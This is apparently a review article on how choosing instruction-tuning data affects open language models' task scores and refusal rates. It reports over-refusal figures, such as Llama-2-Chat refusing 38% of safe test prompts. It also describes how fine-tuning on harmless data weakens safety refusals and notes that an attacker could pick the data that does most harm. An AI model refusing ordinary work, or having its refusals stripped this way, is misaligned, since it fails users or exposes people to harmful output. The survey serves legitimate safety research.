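# How the Selection of Instruction-Tuning Data Affects Capability and Refusals in Open Language Models

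## Instruction tuning, refusals and the data-selection problem

Instruction fine-tuning further trains a language model on pairs of instructions and desired answers. It turns a model that only continues text into one that answers questions and carries out requests, and it is also one way developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Large instruction datasets contain hundreds of thousands or even millions of these pairs, and developers often train on a selected subset to save computing time and exclude poor examples. Most selection methods are designed to improve task performance, but the selection can also change how often the tuned model refuses. Developers who check only task scores will miss this change.

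### From text predictor to assistant

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) presented four base models from Meta, with 7 to 65 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, in the network), trained on up to 1.4 trillion tokens of public text. A base model does not reliably answer questions. It may well follow a question with another question, since lists of questions are common on the web.

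Fine-tuning continues the training on pairs of instructions and answers. Annotators wrote such pairs for Meta's next models, Llama 2, and Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, print two side by side as examples of helpfulness data and safety data. In the helpfulness example, the instruction asks for a poem to help someone remember the first ten chemical elements, and the answer is a rhyme that starts with hydrogen. In the safety example, the instruction asks for a brutal roast of the user, swearing included, and the answer is a refusal that suggests constructive feedback.

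The training loss treats both pairs alike. For an instruction *x* and an answer *y* made up of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the standard loss, which Qin, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami*, give in their survey of selection methods, comes to this:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{j} \log p_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

Here θ stands for the weights, and *p* is the probability the model gives the next token of the written answer, given the instruction and the answer so far. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with probability 0.05 adds about 3. Instruction tokens add nothing, so the model is trained only to write answers. After each batch of examples, the optimiser computes the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss increases fastest, and moves the weights a small step the opposite way, making the written answers slightly more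 likely.

The formula has no term that treats refusals differently from other responses or preserves the model's earlier behavior. Because every answer comes from the same weights, a training step that makes the poem more likely can also change the model's reply to a request that isn't in the training data.

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, showed that the procedure could be cheap. They started from 175 human-written pairs and prompted OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate more in the same style, which gave them 52,000 pairs for under $500. Tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on these pairs took three hours on eight graphics processors. In a blind comparison rated by the five student authors, the tuned model won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89. Alpaca is the name of both the model and the dataset, and researchers studying data selection kept using the dataset long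 after they stopped using the model. The team warned that they had "not designed adequate safety measures", and gave this as one reason to forbid commercial use.

Llama-2-Chat, released in July 2023, went through much more tuning. Its developers, Touvron and colleagues, set aside millions of third-party examples in favour of 27,540 annotations of their own, because the smaller, higher-quality set gave notably better results. They then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which annotators compare two answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the chat model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. They collected more than 1.4 million comparisons and trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, since the two aims sometimes conflict and a single model might do poorly at both. Later models with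 "Instruct" in their names, such as Llama-3-Instruct, are like Llama-2-Chat in being ready to use and a common starting point for further tuning.

### Two starting points

A developer can start with a base model or an aligned model, which already follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Researchers often treat the two cases as one, though the same tuning data pose different problems in each.

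A base model learns to refuse only if its tuning data includes something that teaches it to. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2024) found several popular instruction-tuned models highly unsafe and attributed this to tuning that stressed only helpfulness. Adding about 3% safety examples (a few hundred pairs) to the tuning data of a model like LLaMA made it substantially safer. An aligned model already refuses, and the worry is that further tuning will undo this. If a model gives harmful answers to 16% of harmful prompts after tuning, that would be a fine result if it started as a base model but a bad one if it started as Llama-2-Chat.

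A model's label does not show which case applies. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found in *XSTest* that the first version of Mistral-7B-Instruct followed instructions well and complied with even the most unsafe prompts they gave it. After they told Mistral, the company added a release note saying that the model was intentionally unmoderated. For refusals, tuning such a model is close to tuning a base model.

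### Counting refusals

Researchers measure whether a model refuses by sending it a fixed list of harmful prompts and having a judge read the answers. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of prompts that get an answer judged unsafe. Despite the name, many of the prompts are plain requests that don't try to trick the model.

The simplest judge is a keyword search that counts any answer without phrases such as "I'm sorry" as harmful. A more expensive judge is another language model. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, gave GPT-4 the provider's usage policy, the harmful prompt, the answer and a scoring guide, and asked it to score the answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5. A refusal or deflection scores 1, and full compliance scores 5. They computed the average score and a "harmfulness rate", the share of answers that score 5. That rate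 is in effect a strict ASR, since an answer with some prohibited content but less than full compliance scores 4 and isn't counted. Figures from different judges can't be converted into each other. On one tuned model's answers to the same prompts, the keyword search flagged 45% as harmful, and the GPT-4 judge gave 32% a score of 5.

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect ASR of zero, so researchers also count over-refusals, meaning refusals of harmless requests. The usual test is XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts of ten types, all worded similarly to unsafe ones. Some use a word with two senses ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), others a violent verb with a harmless target (killing weeds), and others a fictional setting such as a video game. To detect models that comply with everything, XSTest also includes 200 unsafe counterparts, many made by small edits, such as changing killing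 a Python process to killing a person.

Röttger and colleagues sorted the answers by hand into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, in which the model both refuses and helps. The largest Llama-2-Chat model, with 70 billion parameters, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 22% when it ran with its original system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). Without the system prompt, it fully refused 14%. Mistral-7B-Instruct fully refused under 1%. A drop in refusals after tuning is therefore not necessarily bad, because some of the lost refusals may have been to safe prompts. Researchers need to count refusals on both safe and unsafe prompts to tell which kind a model has lost.

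### How harmless data weakened Llama-2-Chat

Qi and colleagues published the founding result for aligned models in October 2023. They tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat on two ordinary datasets, Alpaca and Dolly. Employees of the software company Databricks wrote Dolly's roughly 15,000 pairs. The team followed Meta's official recipe, updating all the weights in one pass through the data, with a learning rate (the size of each step) of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 128 examples per batch. They ran the same test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's tuning service.

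Before training, the researchers searched both datasets for sensitive phrases and removed the safety-related examples (1,902 from Alpaca and 387 from Dolly) to imitate a developer who had not considered safety. For the test, they wrote 330 harmful prompts, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. The system prompt was the same before and after tuning, so it cannot explain the difference.

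| Model | Tuning data | Average harmfulness score (1–5), before → after | Answers scored 5, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 1.05 → 1.79 | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 1.05 → 1.61 | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 1.29 → 2.47 | 5.5% → 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 1.25 → 2.11 | 4.5% → 23.9% |

After Llama-2-Chat was fine-tuned on Alpaca, the number of harmful prompts it fully complied with rose from one to 53 out of 330. The damage was far greater when the same researchers trained the model on 100 explicitly harmful pairs, after which 80% of its answers scored 5. On AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful instructions, the Alpaca-tuned model's compliance rate, judged by keywords, rose from 0% to only 5.2%. The increase in compliance is well supported, but its size depends a good deal on the judging method and the prompts.

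The clean-up matters too. A developer who trained on Alpaca as published, with its safety-related examples still inside, might have seen a smaller loss.

Qi and colleagues offered two possible causes. One is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose an old skill while they train on a new one. The other is a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, in which practice at complying makes a model less ready to refuse. If forgetting were the only cause, the choice of examples would matter mainly through how far it moved the weights, but if practice at complying does the harm, some examples should be much worse than others. The researchers suspected this, and warned that an attacker might look for the entirely harmless data that most weaken refusals. Later studies found that a small part of a dataset can cause most of the damage.

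These percentages are specific to models that are now old, but other studies have repeatedly found the same effect. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) aligned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on safety data, then tuned them on school mathematics problems, a sentiment-classification task or code. Tuning on these harmless data raised the attack success rate. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) extends the finding to models that take sound as input. Tuning on harmless recordings selected by a proximity filter raised the success rate of harmful requests from single digits to as much as 87%. The tuned models could still detect harmful requests internally but had lost their tendency to refuse them.

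Researchers have not agreed on how tuning weakens refusals. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several possible mechanisms, which may well operate together. Alignment may depend mostly on the first few tokens of an answer and a small share of the weights, so a little training can undo it. Tuning may move the weights out of a "safe basin", a region around the aligned model where the model still refuses. Or the cause may lie in the data, for instance in how closely the tuning examples resemble those that taught the model to refuse. Only this last explanation directly concerns the choice of examples.

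### Choosing a subset

Qi and colleagues trained on the whole of each cleaned dataset. Most work on data selection asks instead which part to use. Write *D* for the pool of available pairs, *k* for the budget, and θ_S for the weights after training on a subset *S*. The ideal choice is then

$$S^* = \arg\max_{S \subseteq D,\; |S| = k} \text{Perf}(\theta_S)$$

where Perf is performance on a set of tasks. *Add-One-In* (2025) sets a more modest goal, a subset much smaller than the pool that does about as well as the full data.

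Nobody can solve this problem directly, because Alpaca alone has more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ subsets of 1,000 examples, and each would need its own training run. Practical methods therefore replace the training run with a score that takes little compute. Qin and colleagues describe these methods as a function *q* that scores each example and a sampling rule that uses the scores to choose a subset. The rule may take the *k* highest-scoring examples or draw examples at random with probability proportional to their scores. The survey sorts the scores into three families: quality (clear instructions and correct answers), diversity (how much of the range of tasks and topics the subset covers), and importance (how much an example would change the model).

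A score of this kind is only a proxy. Adding up individual scores ignores how examples interact. For example, two near-copies of an excellent instruction-response pair contribute about twice the score of one, though the second teaches the model little.

The case for selecting instruction-tuning data rests on the finding that quality matters more than quantity, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) take as their starting point in *A Survey on Data Selection for LLM Instruction Tuning*. Much of the evidence comes from small selected datasets. According to *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025), studies often select about 10,000 examples from pools of some hundreds of thousands, while developers in practice use datasets of 300,000 to millions of examples.

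### The objective that selection rules leave out

Perf does not include refusals. *T-SHIRT* (2025), a quality-based selection method, looks only for high-quality subsets and leaves safety to future work. A quality filter may well remove pairs with harmful answers, but tuning on harmless data can still make a model refuse less, as it did with Llama-2-Chat.

Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, write the missing part down. They describe a tuned model by eight behaviours, and two of these are the refusal rate on harmful requests and the refusal rate on harmless ones. They keep the two apart because a selection rule can improve one and damage the other. They then ask how a rule moves the behaviours compared with random selection from the same pool. For a single training step the answer is approximately

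$$\Delta \approx -\eta \, J \, (\bar{g}_{\text{rule}} - \bar{g}_{\text{random}})$$

where η is the step size, each *ḡ* is the average gradient of the examples selected, and the matrix *J* records how each behaviour responds to a small change in the weights. Two subsets can lower the task loss equally and still push the weights in different directions, and along some of those directions refusals change. The formula covers one small step and cannot tell a developer how large the drift will be after thousands.

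Experiments suggest that data selection affects refusals enough to matter. Zeng and colleagues tuned an instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B on subsets of a pool of about 300,000 pairs, using rules that score examples during training to select between 1% and 25% of the pool. Rules that led to statistically indistinguishable task accuracy led to sharply different refusal rates. The make-up of the selected data predicted whether the refusal rate rose or fell.

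Their pool mixed instruction, mathematics and code data with refusal examples, so each rule determined both which task examples to use and how many refusals to include. These choices are separate. Selecting task data means deciding which skills and styles to train, and which examples to exclude because they weaken refusals. For safety data, the decision is which harmful prompts to pair with safe answers and how many such pairs to add. *DataRx* (2026) divides work on safety data into studies that build a dedicated safety set and train on it alone, and studies that train on safety and general data together.

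Adding safety data partly restores safety but can reduce general ability. When Qi and colleagues mixed 500 safety examples into Alpaca, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers that scored 5 fell from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) combined one safety dataset with each of three general ones and trained all the weights. With all three, larger gains in safety came with larger losses in general ability.

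A developer who selects from an unsorted pool makes both choices without noticing. Qi and colleagues found 1,902 safety-related examples in Alpaca, or 3.7% of the dataset. Bianchi and colleagues made a LLaMA model substantially safer with a slightly smaller share. A random draw of 1,000 pairs from Alpaca would keep about 37 of the safety-related examples. A rule that favours long answers could discard nearly all of them if their answers are short, and the resulting model's task scores might not show the loss.

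## Random selection and quality scores

Uniform random selection gives every pair in the pool the same chance of entering the subset. It needs no scoring model, and the only setting is the size of the subset. Quality scores instead estimate which pairs will teach a model most. Several studies have compared the two methods on task performance, with mixed results, but very little evidence exists on how quality scores affect refusals.

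### What a random draw keeps

A random subset roughly keeps the pool's proportions. If refusals, or any other kind of example, make up a share *p* of the pool, a random subset of *k* pairs contains *kp* of them on average, with a standard deviation of about √(*kp*(1 − *p*)). In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) sorted three question-answering datasets into clusters and found that random subsets matched the clusters' proportions more closely than subsets chosen by any of five difficulty scores.

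A small random subset can differ noticeably from the pool in its share of refusals. Suppose 1% of a pool are refusals and a developer draws 100 pairs. The subset contains one refusal on average, but it has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of containing none and about an 8% chance of containing three or more. Two developers who follow the same recipe with different random seeds can therefore teach their models different things about refusing, and one may teach nothing about it. With 1,000 pairs, the expected number of refusals is 10, with a standard deviation of about 3, and a subset without any is very unlikely.

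A random sample also keeps the pool's flaws, such as an imbalance among its sources. The millions of examples in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* came mostly from two sources. Llama 2 7B was tuned on 10,000 random examples from a 200,000-example sample of that pool and scored 18.4 on AlpacaEval. In this test, a language model judges open-ended answers. Drawing equally from every source raised the score to 33.2.

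Random selection is the baseline for every other rule because it takes almost no compute, so a score that takes hours to compute is worth using only if it beats random selection. Many papers instead compare their subset with the full pool, which is a weaker test because a random subset can beat the full pool too. In *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an aligned model from Alibaba, on three pools of 52,000 to 100,000 examples. In all three cases, 10,000 random examples gave a better average than the whole pool, by 0.7 to 2.7 points. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the whole pool gave the better average each time, by 1.1 to 1.6 points. When a rule "beats the full data", some or all of the gain may therefore come from using fewer examples rather than from how the rule chose them.

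### How the scores work

Diddee and Ippolito (2025), in *Chasing Random*, tested four well-known rules, which between them cover the main ideas.

AlpaGasus uses a stronger model, GPT-3.5, to score each pair from 1 to 5, and the developer keeps the pairs with the highest scores. SelectIT, a related method that Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, instead prompts an open model for a rating and compares the probabilities of the tokens "1" to "5". The most probable rating gets more weight when its probability is well above the others. SelectIT then repeats the prompt in several wordings and lowers a pair's score if the ratings disagree.

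Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) uses the training loss itself. A model computes its average loss per token on the answer twice, with the instruction in front of it and without:

$$\text{IFD}(x, y) = \frac{L(y \mid x)}{L(y)}$$

If the loss is 2.0 without the instruction and 1.0 with it, the IFD is 0.5. A score close to 1 means that the instruction hardly helped the model predict the answer, and the method assumes the model has the most to learn from such pairs. An answer unrelated to its instruction would also score close to 1, so the score can't reliably separate hard pairs from bad ones. Before scoring, the developer sorts the instructions into 100 clusters, takes 10 pairs from each, and briefly trains a model on these 1,000 pairs as a warm-up. The developer then uses that model to score the whole pool and keeps the highest-scoring pairs. A variant called Superfiltering uses less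 compute by having a small model do the scoring for a larger one.

Papers differ in how they compute this ratio. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, divide perplexities, the exponentials of the average losses. If one answer's loss falls from 2.0 to 1.0 and another's falls from 0.8 to 0.4, both have a loss ratio of 0.5, but their perplexity ratios are 0.37 and 0.67. The examples selected by "IFD" may therefore differ between papers.

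DEITA scores complexity and quality separately. ChatGPT first rewrites sample pairs into more complex or better versions and grades the results. The developers then train two small models on those grades, and these models score the whole pool with little compute. DEITA builds the subset one pair at a time and skips any candidate too similar to the pairs already chosen, so it is partly a diversity rule.

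The last rule is to sort the pool by the length of the answer and keep the longest.

### Scores against random subsets

Diddee and Ippolito tuned LLaMA-7B in more than 60 configurations. They selected 1,000 to 10,000 examples from each of four pools: Alpaca, Dolly, a sample of the older task collection FLAN, and Evol, a set of simple instructions that ChatGPT rewrote to be harder. As a baseline, they drew three random samples, and usually redrew any that overlapped by more than 30% with the examples they had selected by rule.

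No rule beat random selection consistently across the benchmarks. On AlpacaEval, only DEITA stayed ahead in every configuration, and it lost nearly 15% of its lead when the budget grew from 5,000 to 10,000 examples. The other rules changed rank. On Dolly, IFD was the best rule at 5,000 examples and the worst at 10,000, so a developer who chose a rule from a pilot at the smaller budget would have picked the worst one for the larger budget.

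The choice of benchmark mattered as much. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, random selection came last, but it was competitive once the researchers averaged over more tasks. At 10,000 examples, the rules that did well on AlpacaEval tended to do slightly worse on IFEval, whose prompts include requirements that a program can check. Many of these differences are tiny. The MMLU scores were all between about 33% and 36%, and guessing gives 25%. LLaMA-7B may be too weak for MMLU to show differences between the rules.

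The scores seem to carry some information. Diddee and Ippolito also drew random subsets only from the examples that no rule had chosen, and in most tests these did worse than everything else. The rules apparently work better for identifying poor examples than for ranking good ones.

Larger pools don't help the scores. In *Large-Scale Data Selection*, 10,000 examples with high IFD gave Llama 2 7B an average of 38.7 over seven tasks, against 40.9 for random examples. When the pool grew from 200,000 examples to 5.8 million, the IFD average fell to 35.8 and the random one barely moved. The averages hide a striking split:

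| 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000 | Random | High IFD |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (open-ended answers) | 18.4 | 45.9 |
| SQuAD (short answers from a passage) | 83.5 | 57.9 |
| TydiQA (questions in several languages) | 52.7 | 38.7 |
| Average of all seven tasks | 40.9 | 38.7 |

Selecting for high IFD probably favours free-form writing over tasks with one short correct answer, so whether a high score indicates "quality" depends on what the model is for. Xia and colleagues used two other large pools, one of about a million examples and one of about 440,000, and found it hard to beat random selection significantly with nearly all the rules they tried.

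*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) provides an unusually clean comparison of quality scores and random selection. The researchers scored about 62,600 reasoning examples for how well structured the reasoning was and trained on the top quarter. As a control, they trained the same way on a random quarter. Before running the control, they registered a prediction that the top quarter would win by more than 2 points. Training on the top quarter gave an average of 69.5, and training on the random quarter gave 69.0, a difference well within noise. Training on the whole pool also gave 69.5. For code, *Random Selection Reveals Implicit Knowledge Consensus in Code Generation* compares ways of choosing among solutions that have already passed verification. Random choice was competitive on every model, and its performance varied less between models than that of the complex rules.

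### The case for long answers

Selecting data by answer length has worked better than such a crude measure would suggest. *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Shen, 2024) argued that tuning mostly teaches a style of answering, and that a detailed answer is a better example of style than a merely correct one. Shen tuned Llama 2 7B on subsets of Alpaca, Dolly and WizardLM (a pool of rewritten instructions, like Evol) and had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to prompts from five public test sets. GPT-4 saw each pair in both orders, and a win counted only if it held in both. The winning score is 1 plus the difference between wins and losses divided by the number of prompts, so a score of 1 is a tie.

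| Winning score against a random subset of the same size | Longest answers | Highest ChatGPT ratings | Most diverse instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 1,000 examples | 1.46 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| Alpaca, 9,000 | 1.36 | 1.16 | 1.04 |
| WizardLM, 4,200 | 1.14 | 1.09 | 1.01 |
| Dolly, 1,000 | 1.28 | 0.98 | 1.11 |
| Dolly, 3,000 | 1.25 | 1.16 | 0.98 |

Selecting the longest answers is the only rule that wins every row by a clear margin, but training on the 1,000 longest WizardLM answers gave worse results than training on the full pool.

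A model trained on long answers may write long answers, which GPT-4 may rate higher for their length. Shen inspected 50 of the wins and found only four in which GPT-4 had rated a worse answer higher because it was more detailed. Telling GPT-4 to ignore length left 94% of its verdicts unchanged, but that could also mean that it can't follow the instruction. Better evidence comes from seven benchmarks that don't call for long answers. On these, the model tuned on the 1,000 longest Alpaca answers averaged 49.9, compared with 47.9 for the one tuned on the random subset and 46.2 for the one tuned on the full pool.

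Diddee and Ippolito, however, found that training on the examples with the longest answers did not consistently beat training on random ones under a version of the AlpacaEval win rate that corrects for length. Some of Shen's large margins on open-ended prompts therefore probably reflect the judge's bias toward long answers. The two-point gain on the benchmarks is more believable, and selecting by length takes almost no compute.

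### Gains from 1% to 10% of the data

Several 2026 papers nevertheless report that training on a small, high-scoring subset works better than training on the full dataset. *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, AAAI 2026) compares a model's loss on an answer with and without a similar solved example in the prompt. It keeps the pairs on which the example helps least or does most harm, on the theory that these expose a weakness in the model. Averaged over four benchmarks, Llama 2 7B scored 56.2 when trained on the top 1% of Alpaca (520 pairs), 57.4 with the top 10%, and 55.3 with all 52,000 pairs.

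Han and Huang prefer pairs that make related instructions easier for the model to answer when placed in the prompt as an example. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B models fine-tuned on their 10% subsets beat those fine-tuned on the full pool, with winning scores of 1.17 to 1.31.

These results contradict *Chasing Random* less directly than they seem to, because their main comparisons are with the full pool. In Han and Huang's experiments, every rival rule also beat the full pool, including IFD (1.19 to 1.29) and DEITA (1.08 to 1.14). Since all the rules won, training on less data is probably part of the reason, but only a comparison with a random 10% could show how large a part. Jiang and colleagues did test random subsets in a side experiment on LLaMA-7B, and the subsets always did worse than the full pool. Diddee and Ippolito fine-tuned the same base model and found that random subsets often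 beat the full pool. The training settings may explain the disagreement, since Diddee and Ippolito did not tune theirs for the full datasets.

Han and Huang compared their selection method with random sampling in one experiment, on medical questions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 46.0% on the MedQA exam after training on their chosen 30% of a medical dataset, 29.5% after training on a random 30%, and 44.2% after training on the full dataset. This is a large advantage for selection, but random sampling did far worse here than the other studies would suggest. On the same exam, Mistral 7B scored higher after training on the random 30% than on the full dataset.

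The strongest evidence for scoring comes from Li and colleagues, who included random selection in their main table and averaged results over five training runs. Their method samples five answers from the model for each instruction and measures how widely the answers spread and in how many directions. It then selects the highest-scoring instructions from each of 1,000 clusters.

| Average over reasoning, knowledge and code | Random 10,000 | SelectIT | IFD | Answer spread |
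|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Alpaca-GPT4 | 46.1 | 45.4 | 48.9 | 50.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, WizardLM | 48.0 | 45.4 | 50.2 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CoT | 38.7 | 36.9 | 44.3 | 45.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Alpaca-GPT4 | 66.8 | 65.5 | 67.2 | 69.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, WizardLM | 64.7 | 63.7 | 64.1 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, CoT | 60.1 | 60.0 | 61.8 | 62.7 |

Alpaca-GPT4 is Alpaca with answers from GPT-4, and CoT is a pool of worked reasoning examples. The new method beats random selection in all six cases, by 2.3 to 6.5 points. IFD beats it in five of the six, and SelectIT loses in all of them. A quality score can therefore beat random selection under a fair test, but even a respectable one may not.

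This advantage depends heavily on the method's settings, however. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Alpaca-GPT4, changing the number of clusters from 1,000 to 500 cut the average score from 50.9 to 46.2, and using 2,000 clusters gave 45.9. Both are about the same as random selection, which scored 46.1. Sampling the answers at a higher temperature (with more randomness) lowered the average to 42.9. The default settings scored best on the benchmarks that Li and colleagues report, and a developer with a different pool would have to find good settings again.

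### What scoring costs

Selection is supposed to save computing, so its own cost counts against it. A rule has to score the whole pool however few examples it will keep. Diddee and Ippolito priced this on a rented machine with eight graphics processors at about $8 an hour:

| Pool | GPT-3.5 ratings | IFD | DEITA | Training on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evol (about 200,000) | $50 | $427 | $130 | $216 |
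| FLAN sample (88,000) | $21 | $188 | $57 | $29 |
| Alpaca (52,000) | $13 | $111 | $34 | $16 |
| Dolly (15,000) | $4 | $32 | $10 | $5 |

IFD cost more than training on the entire pool in all four cases, and about seven times more for Alpaca. DEITA cost more in three cases. The ratings cost less in all four, and random and longest-answer selection cost almost nothing.

The IFD figures look too high to be inherent in the method. *Large-Scale Data Selection* uses the usual estimate that a training step takes about three times as much computation per token as running the model. Three passes of training therefore take as much computation as running the model over the pool nine times. IFD runs it over the pool only twice, plus a short warm-up, so it should take roughly a quarter of the computation of full training. The measured figures are probably higher because the code is slow. Diddee and Ippolito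 estimated that IFD takes 855 minutes on Alpaca. Jiang and colleagues, on different hardware, timed it at 161 minutes and Superfiltering at 8.

A developer can also compute scores once and reuse them in many training runs. It is harder to save computing when choosing the right selection rule. Diddee and Ippolito tried to pick the best rule using LoRA, a light form of tuning that trains a small set of added weights, but found no useful correlation with the results of full tuning. Training on all of a pool the size of Alpaca costs $16, so saving on computing is a poor reason to select from it, and the risk that some of the data does harm is a better one.

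### Quality scores and refusals

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* that examples with high quality scores can still weaken a model's refusals.

How much this matters in ordinary use is unknown. A literature search found no study that measures refusals after a developer selects ordinary task data by ratings, IFD, DEITA or answer length. The closest evidence comes from Zeng and colleagues, whose rules for scoring examples during training produced different refusal rates at the same task accuracy.

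The reasons to expect an effect differ by selection rule. Selecting the longest answers drops short refusals and drastically changes the mix of tasks. Shen found that "write", "generate", "create" and "compose" made up 70% of the main verbs in the instructions of the 1,000 Alpaca pairs with the longest answers. Selecting by rating could favor or remove refusals, because a grader asked about helpfulness may rate a refusal low, while one that takes the request into account may rate it highly. The effect of IFD is harder to predict. A stock refusal reads much the same whatever the request, which suggests that the instruction adds little and the score is high. But a harmful request also makes a refusal more likely, which lowers the score.

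Losing refusals from the data matters most for a base model. For an aligned model, training on a small subset may even be safer than training on the whole pool, because it changes the weights less. At 128 examples per batch, three passes over 1,000 pairs take about 24 updates, compared with about 1,200 for all of Alpaca. A scored subset could therefore preserve refusals better than the full pool because it is smaller, even if the scoring has no effect on refusals.

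A fair test would compare the scored subset with several random subsets of the same size, count the refusals in each, and test the tuned models on both harmful and harmless prompts. Li and colleagues' experiment on answer spread came close to this, with two aligned models and a random baseline, but its six benchmarks covered only reasoning, knowledge and code.

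## Selection by similarity

Similarity-based selection, unlike quality scoring, depends on what the model is for. The developer collects a few examples of a target task, often fewer than a hundred, and keeps the pairs in the pool that most resemble them. This often improves task performance at small data budgets, and random selection tends to catch up at larger ones. Models seem to lose somewhat more refusals when the task data resembles the safety data that taught them to refuse, but nobody has shown that selecting for a target task necessarily reduces refusals.

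### Similarity between texts

To compare two examples, a developer turns each into a vector and computes the cosine similarity of the vectors *a* and *b*:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\| \, \|b\|}$$

The dot product *a* · *b* multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖*a*‖ is the length of *a*. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96.

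The vectors can be embeddings from a small sentence encoder, a model trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. They can also come from the language model's own hidden states, the vectors it computes for each token when making a prediction. A method called RDS+ averages the hidden states over the whole text and gives later tokens more weight, so the tokens of a four-token text would count 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, RDS+ did better than every other method tested at various selection sizes, in experiments with up to 2.5 million examples.

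Small details of the method matter. An older version, RDS, uses only the last token's hidden state, and Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, found it worse than random selection on all three of their benchmarks. In one of their examples, the target was a question in Bengali about a passage of text. RDS picked a Bengali hate-speech example, and a word-matching method picked a Bengali fill-in-the-blank exercise, so both matched the target's language but not its task. Their own method picked an English question about a passage.

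### Similarity between gradients

That method, LESS, ignores wording and compares how two examples would change the model's weights. The argument for it needs only a little calculus. Suppose a developer trains on a candidate example *z* with learning rate η. Plain gradient descent moves the weights from θ to θ′ = θ − η∇ℓ(*z*), where ∇ℓ(*z*) is the gradient of the loss on *z*. If the step is small, the loss on a target example *t* changes by about its own gradient times the movement of the weights:

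$$\ell(t; \theta') - \ell(t; \theta) \approx \nabla \ell(t) \cdot (\theta' - \theta) = -\eta \, \nabla \ell(t) \cdot \nabla \ell(z)$$

So training on *z* lowers the loss on *t* when the two gradients have a positive dot product, and raises it when the dot product is negative. This is a first-order approximation, which ignores the curvature of the loss.

Take a model with only two weights, a target whose gradient is (2, 1), and a learning rate of 0.1:

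| Candidate | Gradient | Dot product with target | Estimated change in target loss | Cosine with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0.5) | 2.5 | −0.25 | 1.00 |
| B | (4, −2) | 6 | −0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | (−1, 1) | −1 | +0.10 | −0.32 |

Training on C would make the model worse at the target. Training on B would improve it the most because B's gradient is long, even though it points partly in the wrong direction and A's gradient points in exactly the right one.

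Xia and colleagues rank by cosine, which puts A first. Their reason is practical. The gradient of an example is an average over the tokens of its answer, and short answers tend to have longer gradients. Ranking by dot product therefore fills the subset with short answers, and the tuned model did markedly worse. They also replace the candidate's gradient with the update that Adam would make. Adam is the usual optimiser for language models, and it rescales the step for each weight using running averages of past gradients. The full score adds up the cosines over several saved versions of the model:

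$$\text{score}(z, t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar{\eta}_i \cos\big(\nabla \ell(t; \theta_i), \, \Gamma(z; \theta_i)\big)$$

Here θ*ᵢ* is the model after pass *i* of a warm-up run, η̄*ᵢ* is the average learning rate in that pass, and Γ is the Adam update.

The developer trains on a random 5% of the pool for four passes with LoRA and saves the weights after each pass. The developer then computes a gradient for every example in the pool at each of the four saved sets of weights. A random projection shrinks each gradient to 8,192 numbers while roughly preserving dot products. If the target has several subtasks, such as the 57 subjects of MMLU, each candidate gets its score for the subtask it matches best. The developer keeps the top-scoring 5%.

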